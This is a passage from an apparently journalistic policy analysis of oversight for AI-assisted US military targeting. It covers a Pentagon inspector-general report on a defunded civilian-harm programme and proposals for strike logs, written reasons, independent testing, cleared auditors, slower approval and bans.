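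By February 2025, staff had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress was slow at first because 15 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people and the steering committee did not assign lead offices until December 2024. Then two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but his department acted as though he had. It ended funding for a civilian-harm database that had been on track for first use in October 2025, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. One regional or functional command had shed most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. None of the objectives was complete at the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to be finished.

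The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law, but the under secretary responsible did not agree that he needed one, and the recommendation remained unresolved. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader that he was "in violation of the law right now" (quoted in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). A former head of harm assessments at the Center called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept.

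The report is not about AI, but investigators of AI-assisted strikes would depend on the same staff and database. According to The Intercept, on the day the report came out, the commander of the war against Iran told Congress that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Pentagon had been building a tool that could have helped but stopped funding it, so this gap was not caused by a neural network. The episode suggests that a new law on logging AI use could fail in the same way if the officials it constrains control the money and the staff.

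The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI in September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a Ukrainian institute and an American university. They warned that a human's approval might not amount to control. No one from the Pentagon or its suppliers was on the witness list, so no official had to explain a strike or the lack of records about one. The commission cannot pass laws or withhold money, but it helped assemble a public record, which includes a New York Times article on a drone that killed three Ukrainians under AI guidance alone.

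### Logs and written reasons

The easiest reform would be to require a record of AI use for every strike. The record would have to identify the particular outputs that contributed to the decision, because software with some learned component may help produce nearly every target file, and a bare yes or no would soon be worthless. With such a record, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Qaim in minutes. It would still have had to investigate whether the model was wrong, but it would have known which outputs to examine.

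Software can write most of the record, so workload is a weak objection to this proposal. If the images, scores and text behind each strike took up 500 megabytes, 1,000 strikes a day would produce 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The risk of an enemy stealing the files is a stronger objection, but armed forces already protect target lists and could store these records the same way.

Several senators introduced bills in May and June 2026 that would improve record-keeping. Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon retain records of targeting decisions, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. Adam Schiff's would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Just Security's analysis finds little in these bills about what information investigators would need to reconstruct a decision. Few of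 them require reports on harm to civilians as distinct from technical failures, so harm caused by a detector that worked as designed but relied on an outdated label might not count as an incident.

Written reasons for approval would address a different failure. The lieutenant who spent 40 seconds reviewing the bakery can say only that the score was high. A note made at the time would at least show whether he had considered anything else. The military's complaint about workload is fair here, even if a force requires notes only where civilians are likely to be present. To discourage stock phrases, a supervisor could compare a random sample of notes with the log of what each officer opened. The supervisor could then easily catch an officer who wrote "reviewed recent imagery" without opening an image.

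### Tests and outside auditors

Independent testing could find the roof vent problem before anyone died. Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if they made no more errors than trained human operators. Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present.

Such tests need to be large. If testers show a detector 600 civilian buildings and it flags none, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.5 per cent, because a detector with that rate would flag at least one building in about 95 of 100 such tests (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). The result holds only for buildings like those in the test. If the developers retrain the detector every few weeks, testers have to repeat the test each time, and commanders may object to waiting for paperwork while the enemy updates its drones overnight.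 A reasonable compromise would be to test every new version automatically on images the developers have never seen, and to run a full trial before anyone uses the detector in a new kind of terrain.

Testing doesn't stop a government from keeping the results secret. To address this, a legislature could appoint outside auditors with security clearances to examine the model and the strike records without revealing either to an enemy. Britain oversees surveillance in a similar way. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has inspectors who examine the intelligence agencies' secret work, and publishes an annual report with the sensitive parts removed.

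Auditors of this kind would address the outer box more directly than any other proposal. They would need a budget that the defense secretary cannot cut, the power to make officials respond, and contracts that oblige suppliers to open their models to them. A deadline for publishing at least a summary would also matter, given how long the Minab report has gone unpublished. Armed forces may fear leaks and second-guessing by people who have never been in combat. Former officers could serve among the auditors, but it would be hard to find enough people who understand neural networks, hold a clearance and don't work for one of the suppliers.

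### Slower approval and bans

Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth told senators AI gives the military an advantage in everything from awareness of the battlefield to "targeting cycles". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for urgent attention to the risks but accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy, because AI can process information at speeds no human team can match. A crew facing an incoming missile has no time for a second review. But most targets are not missiles in flight, and a force could keep quick approval for urgent threats while taking longer over planned attacks on buildings that normally serve civilian purposes.

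Just Security cites an estimate by Airwars that American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, an average of 425 a day. If a fifth of them were buildings of this kind and two analysts each spent half an hour on every one, the work would take 85 hours a day, or about eleven people on eight-hour shifts. Central Command had ten civilian-harm specialists before the cuts. The extra time would help only if the analysts used it to get new evidence, since another half-hour with the same database entry would not have saved the school in Minab. None of the Senate bills deals with the pace of operations.

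Bans are the most drastic proposal. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill forbids autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and drops the waiver in Slotkin's original text. A separate House bill, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would reserve the final decision on lethal force for humans. Both bills might prevent cases in which a weapon makes an error that nobody foresaw or could stop, but they would change little for the colonel, who did make the final decision.

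These bills also do not ban opaque models as such. Banning them for every lethal function would rule out almost all image detectors, including those that help crews recognise a school, and could lead to more deaths if the readable replacements made more mistakes. The law would also have to define opacity, and a careless definition would let a supplier comply by attaching a heat map that misrepresents what its detector responds to. A ban makes more sense for software that rates people or ranks targets, because readable models are a realistic alternative for those tasks. It would not have affected the mistaken label in the Minab database.

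A clause in the House's version of the defense bill could matter more than the bans. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, and add requirements for auditability and traceability. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would be a "big change". The Pentagon would still write the new rules and enforce them on itself. The clause has to survive negotiations between the two chambers, which usually pass a compromise text in December or January.
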